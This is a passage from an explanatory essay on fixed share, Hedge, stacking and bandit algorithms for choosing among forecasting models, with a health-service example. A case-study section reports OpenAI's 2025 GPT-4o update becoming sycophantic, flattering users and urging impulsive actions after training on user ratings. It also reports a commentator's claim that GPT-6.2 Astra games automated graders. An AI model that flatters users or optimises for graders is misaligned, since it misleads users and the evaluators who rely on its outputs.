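But a more careful analysis wouldn't improve the bound much. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that Hedge's own bound is already tight. For tracking regret, *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) describes a simple way to force a large regret on any learner, which is to divide the period into equal blocks and make all the losses random. In every block one option comes out ahead by luck, and the comparison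 sequence, chosen in hindsight, picks that option. The learner can't predict which option it will be, so its regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$. In this worst case, no model is really better than another, and the changes of "best model" are noise. A society would therefore lose little by choosing badly, even though its tracking regret would be high.

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* gives a method whose bound is tighter when losses change less from one week to the next. In the two-model example, the losses change only at the start and at the swap, so with the best learning rate the bound is about 7 units over all 400 weeks. Real weekly scores fluctuate, so the figure for a health service probably lies between 7 and the general bound.

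In Hu's measurements, fixed share's advantage over Hedge depended heavily on the data. On simulated sequences of 600 rounds with 32 models, covering seven kinds of change, fixed share's tracking regret was 15 to 32 per cent lower than Hedge's. On records of household electricity use, where the models were simple forecasting rules, it was only about 4 per cent lower. On the same records, a rule that varied both how much weight was shared and which models received it had roughly half Hedge's regret. The electricity figures come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of the exact differences, but they suggest that a constant minimum can be rather crude protection on real data.

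The number of models matters much less. In another of Hu's simulations, going from 64 models to 1,024 raised fixed share's regret from 61 to 67.

### Could a society simply start afresh?

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) proves that restarting and fixed share are the same method. This result bears directly on the objection that a society doesn't need a minimum weight for every model, because it could rely entirely on the leader until a shift occurs and then give every available model an equal chance again.

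The restarting method comes from Hazan and Seshadhri. Each week it starts a new copy of Hedge with equal weights on all models, keeps the older copies running, and weights each copy by its results since it started. If every new copy receives a fraction α of the total weight on copies, the combined weights on the models are exactly those of fixed share with sharing rate α. Sharing 1 per cent of the weight each week is therefore the same as giving 1 per cent to a new copy each week, in case a shift has just happened.

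The objector can drop the weekly hedging if someone will notice the shift. In the two-model example, a service that used plain Hedge and restarted it with equal weights $d$ weeks after the swap would lose about $3 + 0.4d$ units more than a learner who knew the date, while fixed share at α = 0.01 would lose 11.8 more. Restarting is better if it happens within about 22 weeks, and a hospital board that saw its loss triple from 0.2 to 0.6 would surely act sooner. With noisy scores and a smaller change, the board might not act in time, and each false alarm would add about 1.5 units of loss from relearning.

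Restarting works only if the other models are still available. In the mathematics, the new copy of Hedge can immediately put half its weight on the minority model, because that model still exists, produces estimates and receives a score. A service that stopped paying for its other four models can't do this, however promptly it notices the shift. It would first have to buy or rebuild them, and in the example each week of delay adds 0.4 to its loss.

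The equivalence also weakens the case for live use. The minimum weight is valuable because it keeps a restart possible, and a tested standby does that without giving any patient the worse model's estimate. On this reading, the theory supports keeping alternatives ready, but using them on real cases only where they would otherwise become less ready.

Adamskiy and colleagues also work out fixed share's exact worst-case adaptive regret, meaning the most it can lose compared with the best model on a given stretch of weeks. They do this for a different loss, which they call mix loss:

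$$-\ln \sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\ell_{t,k}}.$$

If each model gives probabilities for what will happen, mix loss is the usual logarithmic score of the blended forecast. It has no upper limit, since a model that gave zero probability to the actual outcome has an infinite loss. For a stretch from week $t_1$ to week $t_2$ that begins after the first week, the worst case is

$$\ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (t_2-t_1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha(N-1)/N}.$$

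The worst case occurs when the model that is about to be best has an infinite loss just before the stretch begins, which pushes it down to the minimum weight of $\alpha/N$, and all the others have infinite losses from then on. In the first week, fixed share's loss exceeds that model's by $\ln(N/\alpha)$. In each later week the excess is small, and it arises because fixed share keeps giving some weight back to the failed models. With two models and α = 0.01, the worst-case excess over 200 weeks is 5.3 for the first week plus 1.0 for the other 199. Adding up the excess over such stretches gives the usual tracking bound for mix loss.

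For any method a learner might use, some version of fixed share, possibly with a rate that changes over time, has worst-case adaptive regret at least as low on every stretch. The reason is that a minimum weight is unavoidable for any learner that guarantees its regret in any single week will be at most $r$. Any model might be the only one with a finite loss that week, so the learner must always keep a weight of at least $e^{-r}$ on every model. The $N-1$ models that aren't best then hold at least $(N-1)e^{-r}$ between them, and that misplaced weight adds to the learner's regret in every calm week.

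The need for a minimum weight depends on losses having no upper limit. If the loss in any week can't exceed 1, a learner with no weight on the right model can still recover later, so it doesn't have to keep a minimum. Adamskiy and colleagues show that their upper bounds carry over to many other losses, but they leave open whether the matching lower bounds do too. Fixed share is therefore a good method with a proven guarantee for the health service's weekly score, but the optimality proof doesn't show that every good method must resemble it.

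### Choosing the sharing rate

The best constant rate is the frequency of changes. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, gives it as $S/(T-1)$ for $S$ changes over $T$ periods in Herbster and Warmuth's version. The rate is 0.8 per cent for four changes in 520 weeks and 0.25 per cent for one change in 400 weeks. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the harm from choosing a wrong rate matters more than the formula.

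*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) restates a theorem of Monteleoni and Jaakkola on this cost for the logarithmic score. If the best rate in hindsight is $\alpha^*$ and the learner uses α, the extra loss is at most

$$(T-1)\left[\alpha^*\ln\frac{\alpha^*}{\alpha} + (1-\alpha^*)\ln\frac{1-\alpha^*}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

In the ten-year case, if the best rate is 0.8 per cent, a learner who sets the rate ten times too high may lose an extra 28 units, while one who sets it ten times too low may lose an extra 5.6. Similarly, in the two-model table, 0.001 is almost as good as 0.01, but 0.1 is much worse. A society that is unsure how often shifts happen should therefore err towards a small minimum, provided it is large enough to have a practical effect.

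The learner can also estimate the rate from the data. Bousquet starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and updates the estimate as data arrive, which adds at most $\ln 2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln(T-1)$ to the loss. Over 520 weeks that is 3.8 units, less than a tenfold error in the rate could add in either direction. A cruder method runs several copies of fixed share with different rates and weights the copies by their results. *Decadal climate predictions using sequential learning algorithms* (2015) combines climate models in this way. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) does something similar for an investor who each day can follow a forecast, bet against it or ignore it. Its guarantee allows for any number of changes, and the part of the bound that accounts for changes disappears if there are none.

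The minimum can also fall over time. Adamskiy and colleagues analyse a rate of $1/t$, which is 0.5 per cent in week 200 and 0.2 per cent in week 520. Setting it requires no forecast of the number of changes or the length of the process, and its tracking bound is almost as good as that of the best constant rate. A rate of $1/t^2$ falls much faster. Over the whole period it adds less than 1 unit to the mix-loss bound for a learner that never shares, but it allows more loss after a late shift. With two models and a shift in week 200, the bound for the next 200 weeks is about 12, against 6 for the rate of $1/t$. So the theory supports shrinking the minimum as the leader's record grows, but only slowly.

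Another way to reduce the extra loss from sharing is to share only when something seems to be wrong. Bousquet and Warmuth describe two such rules. In the first, based on an earlier algorithm by Herbster and Warmuth, each model gives up weight in proportion to its own loss, so a leader with no losses gives up nothing. In the second, the learner adds up its own losses, shares only when the total reaches 1, and then restarts the count. In their experiments, the first rule did better than sharing at a constant rate. A health service following this approach would use other models more as the leader's errors accumulate and leave the weights alone in good months. This works only if the leader's errors are recorded accurately, since a failure that isn't recorded as a loss wouldn't trigger any sharing.

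Hu criticises constant sharing on similar grounds. A constant rate shares too much weight in calm periods and too little around a shift, and dividing the shared weight equally makes no use of evidence about which model is likely to be best next. Each change of best model adds $\ln(N/\alpha)$ to the bound because every model receives the same fraction of the shared weight. If the learner sends a larger fraction $q$ to the model that does become best, this term falls to $\ln\frac{1}{\alpha q}$. Hu trained a neural network to choose how much weight to share and which models receive it, and it had the lowest average regret in all seven simulated families. It improved on constant fixed share by only 1 to 5 per cent in the simulations, but by much more on the electricity data.

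### Going back to a model that was once good

Equal sharing gives the same share to a model that led for three years as to one that has never led. That is wasteful if old conditions tend to return, as they might after a pandemic or with the seasons. Bousquet and Warmuth's method, called mixing past posteriors, instead distributes the shared weight according to an average of the learner's past weights, known as posteriors. In one version all past weeks count equally, and in another recent weeks count more. A model that once held most of the weight therefore keeps more in reserve than one that never did, so its recovery starts from a higher weight.

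Their main experiment used 20,000 simulated models over 1,400 rounds. The best model changed every 200 rounds, but only three models were ever best, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. The best model's expected loss was 0.0075 a round, and the others' was 0.083. Hedge settled on model 1 and never switched. Fixed share recovered after every change and lost about the same amount each time. Mixing past posteriors recovered faster whenever an earlier model became best again. In a longer run, ten models took turns being best, with about 2,000 rounds between one model's turns, and mixing past posteriors still recovered faster in the second rotation. Fixed share did slightly better during the first rotation, when no earlier model had yet become best again.

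Fixed share did worse than Hedge in one experiment, where model 1 was best for long sections of 200 rounds and model 2 for short sections of 50 in between. The minimum weight added to the learner's loss without any benefit, because each short section ended before model 2 had climbed from that minimum. With mixing past posteriors, the weight held in reserve for model 2 rose a little in each short section, and after five of them it was high enough for the learner to switch in time.

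Assos and colleagues divide the unavoidable extra loss in such a problem, under the logarithmic score, into three parts. If $m$ of the $N$ models take turns at being best, the learner loses about $m\ln(N/m)$ in finding out which they are, $S\ln m$ in choosing among them at the $S$ changes, and $S\ln(T/S)$ in locating the changes. In the experiment with 20,000 models, the first two parts total 33, while fixed share would lose 69 in picking the right model from the full list seven times. Bousquet and Warmuth's method comes close to the minimum loss, but its guarantee includes the loss from locating the changes roughly twice.

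That exception matters when the list of models is short. With five models, picking one afresh adds only $\ln 5$, or 1.6, to the bound for each change, while locating a change among a few hundred weeks adds over 5. The full method's guarantee is worse than fixed share's here because it counts the larger amount twice to remove part of the smaller one. So the health service would have little reason to use the full method, but it could reasonably borrow the idea and give more of its standby budget to a former leader than to a model that has never done well.

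Memory is harder to use when the options don't come as a list. Assos and colleagues study a learner that can choose any point in a continuous range, such as the settings of a model with $d$ adjustable numbers. For one common class of losses, a learner with unlimited computing power can remember good settings and keep its extra loss to order $d + S$. The best practical algorithms known relearn the settings after every change, and their extra loss is of order $dS$. Under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, no practical algorithm can reach $d + S$, even when the best choice only alternates between two settings. A service that stores its earlier models as separate, named versions avoids this problem because it chooses from a short list.

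## What misspecification is, and which kinds a second model can cover

Fixed share helps only if some model on the list is worth switching to and the recorded losses show which one. Either condition can fail, and people often use "misspecification" for three problems that need different remedies: every available model may be wrong, the world may have changed since the losses were recorded (distribution shift), or the score may leave out part of what people care about.

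### When no model is right

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a family of models misspecified if none of them matches the process that produced the data. Collecting more data generally doesn't help, because even with unlimited data, the health service would only learn which of its five wrong models comes closest to that process.

Bayesian updating, a standard way to find that model, starts from prior weights and multiplies each by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. This is Hedge with a learning rate of 1, if the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, known as the log loss. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the weight goes when every model is wrong. With a finite list, it ends up on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence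 from the truth,

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_k) = \sum_x p^*(x)\,\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_k(x)},$$

where $p^*$ gives the true probabilities and $p_k$ those of model $k$. The divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting with the model instead of the truth. Several models may tie for the smallest divergence, and then the weight need not settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much larger families, under conditions on the size of the family and on the prior weight near its best members.

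The least wrong model may forecast worse than a blend of models. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) gives an example with three equally common outcomes, where each model underestimates how often one of them occurs. Two of these models are enough to show this.

| Forecast | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.147 |
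| Model B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.147 |
| Even blend of A and B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.108 |
| Truth | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |

The even blend removes about four fifths of the avoidable loss, but Bayesian updating doesn't settle on it. Models A and B are equally wrong, so the odds between them double or halve at random whenever outcome 1 or 2 occurs. After 1,000 observations, there is about an even chance that random variation has pushed the odds past 100,000 to one in favour of one model or the other.

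The gain depends on blending the two forecasts for each case. If the service used Model A for half of its patients and Model B for the other half, its average log loss would still be 1.147, because every patient would get one of the two wrong forecasts. In the earlier sections, the learner's loss was the weighted average of the models' losses, so no fixed mixture could beat its best member. When all the models are wrong, that is a reason to build an ensemble, but a much weaker reason to have one hospital in ten use a different model.

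A very small weight also achieves little here. Moving 1 per cent of the weight from Model A to Model B brings 4 per cent of the gain from an even blend, and moving 10 per cent brings 37 per cent. A weight of 1 per cent also won't grow quickly, the way it can after a shift, because neither model ever becomes clearly better than the other.

Bervoets and colleagues prove that a learner can find the best mixture of the models by updating more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Each period, it moves only a fraction γ of the way from its current weights to the weights that Bayesian updating would give. If γ shrinks over time, for instance as $1/n$ after $n$ observations, the learner's forecast converges to that of the best mixture. If γ stays constant but small, the weights keep moving but spend most of their time near the best mixture.

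However, a learner with γ equal to $1/n$ can change any model's weight by at most half a percentage point in week 200, no matter how bad that week's results are, so it would react slowly if conditions then changed. The small constant γ is a compromise, and a service would have to choose it without knowing which problem it faces.

### Averaging and stacking

The standard Bayesian method is model averaging, which usually amounts to choosing one model when there is enough data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, argue that it is the wrong method when none of the candidate models is true. They use an older classification with three cases. In the M-closed case, one of the candidates is true, and averaging is appropriate. In the M-complete case, the true model exists and could be written down, but people use simpler ones for convenience.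 In the M-open case, nobody can write down the true model, which is surely the situation when forecasting which patients will deteriorate.

Their alternative, stacking, chooses weights by how well the blend itself would have forecast. For log loss it solves

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The term $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after learning from all the other observations, which stops a model from getting credit for memorising. A service whose models don't learn from its own patients can skip that step and simply find the weights that would have given the best blended forecasts so far.

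In the main example of Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidate models have the correct spread and whole-number means from 1 to 8. Averaging moves towards the model with mean 3, whose divergence from the truth is 0.08. The model with mean 4 isn't much worse, at 0.18, but 1,000 observations typically reduce its weight to around $e^{-100}$. Stacking keeps a mixture of models, and combining 60 per cent of the one with mean 3 and 40 per cent of the one with mean 4 gives a divergence of only about 0.01.

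When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model with mean 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations, averaging gave that model more weight and forecast worse. Stacking didn't change, apart from small numerical fluctuations, because the copies make no new blends possible. Fixed share has the same weakness as averaging. If four of the service's five products are near-copies of one model, four fifths of the equally shared weight goes to what is effectively a single alternative.

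Stacking has limits too. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their estimates of forecasting accuracy were poor when there were fewer than five observations for each parameter. In the example, no blend can match the truth exactly, because mixing bell curves with different centres always gives a distribution that is too wide. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, makes the same point about truths that do not arise by mixing. A simpler limit probably matters more in practice. Blending helps when models err in different directions, but if a patient's risk is 10 per cent and the two models estimate it at 20 and 30, every blend lies between 20 and 30, and the best one puts all its weight on the first model.

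### When the best model changes

Fixed share addresses distribution shift, where it is hard to switch to the new best model in time. But the best model can also change while the world stays the same, because some models need more data than others to perform well.

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They had two simple models forecast the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One used only the previous character, and the other used the previous two and so had many more probabilities to learn. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits, which is log loss measured with base-2 logarithms. After that the other model did better. Bayesian averaging followed the simpler model until the totals drew level at about 310,000 characters.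 For 210,000 characters it was therefore using the worse model, at an average loss of 0.19 bits per character.

Their remedy, the switch distribution, applies Bayesian updating to whole sequences of models, much as fixed share does. When predicting the novel, its forecasts began to resemble the second model's almost as soon as that model became better. If the true model is on the list, the switch distribution also settles on it, under conditions slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. Fixed share at a constant rate can't fully do this.

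A hospital might see the same pattern when it introduces a model that learns from local patients. In the first months, the new model may do worse than the existing one only because it has learned from few cases. Its total loss would then stay higher than the existing model's for some time after it had become the better choice, even if the hospital's mix of patients never changed.

Models that keep learning raise another difficulty after a real shift. Fixed share takes each model's forecasts as given, and a standby that retrains on all the data will have learned from the old conditions as well as the new. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, tested this on artificial data in ten segments of 100 observations, with values rising at one of two rates. In one version, where every segment started again from zero, copies of the models that learned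 only from their own segment had far lower losses than copies that learned from all the data so far. Koolen and van Erven developed versions of fixed share that provide these fresh starts efficiently for one class of learning models. A service with other kinds of models could keep dated copies and retrain one only on data from after the suspected change.

### When the score is wrong

In all of these examples the recorded losses were the ones that mattered, but a very good score on one measure can come with bad results on another. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this in the ordinary task of fitting a curve to points. A coin toss decides how each point is generated. On heads, the point is placed at a random position along a flat line at zero, with random noise added to its height. On tails, it is placed at the origin,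 exactly on the line. The candidate models range from the flat line to complicated curves, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere.

The flat line is the best candidate, both by divergence and by squared error, and it starts with substantial prior weight. Yet as the data accumulated, Bayesian updating moved most of the weight to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly by squared error. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise level the same for every data point, Bayesian updating did very well. The failure doesn't contradict Berk, because results like his need conditions that can fail for rich families of models, though with five fixed models the weight does end up on the least wrong one.

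A blend of curves can have a better log loss than the best single model even though its central predictions are worse. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayesian updating is fine if the goal is low log loss. For low squared error, they recommend a learning rate below 1, which their method, SafeBayes, estimates from the data. In one example with 100 observations, SafeBayes estimated a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. They say further study is needed to find out whether real data often cause this failure.

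According to Jewson, if one of the models is exactly right, many loss functions will lead to it, some more slowly than others. If none is right, different loss functions lead to different answers, even with the same data and models. Log loss, for example, is very sensitive to rare events. If the leader gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to something that then happens and a rival gives it 10 per cent, that one case adds 4.6 more to the leader's loss than to the rival's, as much as being worse by 0.05 every week for 92 weeks. Whether it should count for that much depends on what the forecasts are for.

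Regret bounds take the loss function as given. Suppose that in each round the true loss of model $k$ is its recorded loss $\ell_{t,k}$ plus an error $e_{t,k}$. The learner's true regret against some model $j$ is then

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_k w_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k}-\ell_{t,j}\Big) \;+\; \sum_t\Big(\sum_k w_{t,k}\,e_{t,k}-e_{t,j}\Big).$$

Hedge's guarantee limits the first sum, to 12.9 for five models over 208 weeks. It places no limit on the second.

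In the earlier case, the Sunday score overrates the leader by 0.05, and a rival is really better by 0.03. If the service uses only the leader for 208 weeks, the first sum is −4.2, so the service has scored better than the rival would have. The second sum is 10.4, and the true regret is 6.2. Keeping 1 per cent of the weight on the rival would reduce the regret by only 0.06. That weight would never grow, because the rival does worse every week on the only score the rule uses.

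#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other training changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

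Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations were generally positive, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go by the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

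The older version limited the damage because OpenAI could return to it within a day. It was useful despite closely resembling the new version, because the fault lay in what the update had changed. But a minimum weight would not have detected the fault. Both versions were in use during the trial, as they would be under a minimum weight, and the comparison favoured the worse one because it relied on users' immediate reactions.

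The problem showed up instead in the testers' doubts and in two days of monitoring after the release. This is OpenAI's own account of a single failure, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. A company that stopped every release its testers doubted might lose many good updates. OpenAI nevertheless committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the numerical tests look good.

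#### Guessing among the leading models of late 2026

The second example concerns rankings that organisations may use to choose a model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into a general Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

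One of the nine evaluations tests factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

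Two models with almost the same general score can have a gap of 48 percentage points between them because the index gives little weight to guessing. Under Artificial Analysis' published method, accuracy on this test counts for 10 per cent of the index and avoiding wrong answers for 5 per cent. If avoiding wrong answers counted for about 9 per cent, with everything else scaled down to match, Gemini 4 Carbon would tie with GPT-6.2 Astra. An organisation that follows the index therefore accepts a judgement about the harm of wrong answers that it may never have considered.

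The test results from before Fable 5.2's release allow a more direct comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use the published scores to estimate how many questions out of 100 each model got right and wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
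|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Fable 5.1 gives nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true for someone who checks every answer before using it, but it probably isn't for a ward that acts on the answers at once. If the service recorded only accuracy, Hedge and fixed share would both move most of the weight to Fable 5.1 in either setting.

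The score can also influence which models developers build. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. If all developers train for such a score, keeping a second model won't protect against guessing, because the second model will guess too. But developers can evidently change this behaviour. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

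User opinion can also disagree with the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative despite the model's very high intelligence, and considers the model good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement, but it contrasts with the GPT-4o case, where users' ratings were favourable and misleading.

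### Which problems a minimum weight covers

A minimum weight works well when the best model changes, either because the world has changed or because a slower learner has caught up, but only if the new best model is already on the list and its advantage shows in the recorded losses.

If no model is right, the service needs to blend the models' forecasts and choose the weights by how well the blend performs. Those weights usually need to be larger than a set minimum. Blending reduces errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share.

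If the score is wrong, a minimum weight keeps an alternative available but gives the service no signal to use it. The service also needs a second measure that doesn't share the score's faults and can override it. For example, clinicians could review a random sample of cases each month without knowing which model produced the estimates. The service could then reserve part of its standby budget for the model that does best in the review, even if that model's Sunday score is poor. If the service chose every standby by the Sunday score, the standbys would tend to share the same hidden fault.

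Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If a service tracks 20 unrelated measures and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a rival, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The service would do better to decide in advance on two or three measures, based on the harms it most wants to avoid, and on how large a disagreement should lead it to change models.

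## Learning about models that are little used

Fixed share and the other rules described so far assume that the service sees every model's score every Sunday. A service that has stopped running four of its five models sees only one score. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler learns what the chosen machine paid but not what the others would have paid.

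Under bandit feedback, a service sees only the losses of the model it uses, so the premise that people will notice when the leader fails is only partly true. If the leader's weekly loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the service can see the rise but not whether a rival would have lost 0.3 or 0.5 on the same patients. It therefore doesn't know whether to change models or accept that the patients have become harder to assess. And if a rival improves while the leader stays as good as before, the service's records don't change.

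Bad luck can have the same effect. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) points out that a learner may drop a good option because its first results were poor, and then never see the better results that come later. Similarly, if nobody uses a model, there will be no evidence from use that it has improved.

### Using a model in order to see its score

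EXP3.S, an algorithm from the same paper, adapts fixed share to bandit feedback. In each round, the learner uses one model, picked at random. With probability γ it picks from all $N$ models equally, and otherwise it picks in proportion to a running score $u_{t,k}$ for each model. The probability of using model $k$ is therefore

$$p_{t,k} = (1-\gamma)\frac{u_{t,k}}{\sum_j u_{t,j}} + \frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

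The learner then sees that model's reward, which is 1 minus its loss, and divides it by the probability of having used the model. This gives the estimated reward $\hat{x}_{t,k}$, which is zero for every model not used. A model with a 1 per cent chance of use and a reward of 0.8 gets an estimate of 80 when the learner uses it and 0 the rest of the time, so the estimate is right on average but never close in any one round. Finally, the learner updates the running scores:

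$$u_{t+1,k} = u_{t,k}\,e^{\gamma \hat{x}_{t,k}/N} + \frac{e\alpha}{N}\sum_j u_{t,j}.$$

The last term gives every model a small part of the total score, as the sharing step does in fixed share. The $\gamma/N$ in the first formula, which fixed share doesn't have, means that the service must use each model for some real cases just to find out how good it is.

If the best model changes at most $S$ times in $T$ rounds, and the learner sets α to $1/T$ and chooses γ to suit $S$, the expected tracking regret is at most

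$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{NT\big((S+1)\ln(NT)+e\big)}.$$

The table compares this with the fixed-share bound for ten models and four changes over ten years. In the second row, each patient counts as a round, and there are 200 patients a week.

| Rounds | Fixed share, all scores seen | EXP3.S, one score seen |
|---|---|---|
| 520 weeks | about 100 | 1,275 |
| 104,000 patients | about 1,700 | 22,700 |

With one round per week, the guarantee for EXP3.S is useless, because its limit on extra loss is no lower than 520, the most anyone could lose in 520 weeks. The best γ is then 0.71, so the service would choose its model at random in most weeks. With one round per patient, the best γ falls to 0.06 and each model gets at least 0.6 per cent of patients, but the guarantee still allows an extra loss of 0.22 per patient, compared with 0.016 for fixed share.

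Some of this thirteenfold difference is avoidable. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the order of the bandit bound as $\sqrt{NTS\ln(NT/S)}$, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, or 3.2 for ten models. The rest comes from looser constants. Auer and colleagues prove that no method can keep its regret below order $\sqrt{NT}$ under bandit feedback, even against a single fixed model, so some penalty that grows with the number of models is unavoidable.

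The EXP3.S guarantee also covers only the average over the learner's random choices, and a health service makes those choices once. *Explore no more* (2015) gives another bandit version of fixed share, with a bound that holds with high probability. For the 104,000 patients, it limits the extra loss to about 0.24 per patient with 95 per cent probability, so the added assurance loosens the bound only a little.

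Setting γ requires guessing the number of changes. With full information, the learner can estimate the right sharing rate from the data at little extra loss, but this is much harder under bandit feedback. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier proof that, if an opponent reacts to the learner's choices, no single method can achieve the best order of regret for every number of changes. It shows that one method can do so if the losses are fixed in advance, as they might be when nature causes the changes.

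Zhang's method tosses a coin in each round. On heads it runs a cautious version of EXP3.S, and on tails it tests whether some model has been doing better over a recent stretch, short or long. When the improvements found in these tests add up to a set threshold, it restarts EXP3.S with double the learning rate. The method settles a theoretical question, but a hospital could not rely on its guarantee, which includes a factor of $\log^4 T$, or about 18,000 for 104,000 patients.

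### Running a second model on the same cases

The service can avoid most of this by running a second model alongside the leading one as a tested standby. It then gets scores for both models every week, even if it relies very little on the second.

Suppose the leading model misjudges 20 per cent of patients and a rival would misjudge 15 per cent. If the service uses the rival for 1 per cent of its 200 weekly patients, it gets two results a week. At that rate, it takes two years to collect the 204 or so results needed for the gap of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error. If the service instead runs both models on every patient, and exactly one of them is wrong for 15 per cent of patients, it needs about 236 patients, which takes just over a week. The second method is faster almost entirely because it produces a hundred times as many results from the rival. Using the same patients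 also makes the comparison fairer, because neither model gets easier cases.

Parallel running gives full information only if the outcome doesn't depend on which model the service follows. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a hospital ward that follows the leading model's warning may treat a patient who then stays well, making every model that gave the same warning look wrong. In such cases, only live use of the rival model on randomly chosen patients shows what following it would have achieved. This is a better argument for a live share than the theory of fixed share provides, but it supports a trial with a planned size and end date more than a permanent 1 per cent share.

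### Choosing among language models

For language models, there is usually no later outcome that shows which answer was best, so someone has to pay for a person or another model to score the answers. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to score several models on the same prompt. A learning algorithm sent each of 60,000 prompts to one of six models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of the six was best on more than a third of the prompts, so the algorithm had to learn which model suited which prompt, using a limited number of scored prompts. In one setting, it received all six models' scores on each scored prompt, and in the other it received only the score of the model it had used.

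| Prompts scored | Regret, all six models scored | Regret, only the used model scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 1,839 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

Scoring six models on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 scores, yet the regret was less than half of what the learner had with 20,000 scores of whichever model it used. The gap is also larger than the factor of $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.4, in the paper's theory. One likely reason is that the learner with bandit feedback has to send prompts to models it is unsure about, while the other learner can always use the model that looks best.

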